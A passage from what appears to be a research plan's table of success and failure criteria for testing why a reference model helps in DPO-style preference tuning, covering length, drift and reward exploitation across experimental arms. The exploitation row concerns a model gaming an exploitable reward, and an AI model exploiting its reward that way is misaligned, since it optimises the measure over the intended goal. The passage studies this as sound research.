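| Length | The length arm comes within 3 points of the true arm and beats the zero and constant arms, mainly on pairs with unequal lengths | The length arm does no better than the constant arm, or the true arm clearly beats it |
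| Drift | Arms with and without a reference reach the same quality after tuning, and are equally good at equal KL | A gap of at least 3 points remains after tuning the learning rate and stopping time, or at equal KL |
| Exploitation | After tuning, the penalty helps with the exploitable reward but not with the reliable one | The penalty helps equally with both, or with neither |

These criteria apply separately to quality, forgetting, variety and safety. If the zero arm matched the true arm on chat quality but refused fewer dangerous requests, the drift hypothesis would hold for quality and fail for safety.

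Some results would fit none of the four hypotheses. If the moving arm beat all the others at equal KL, the reference would be doing something useful that a frozen copy does less well. If all the DPO arms ended within 3 points of each other, including the zero arm at its original learning rate and stopping point, the reference would be unnecessary in that setting, so there would be no benefit to explain.
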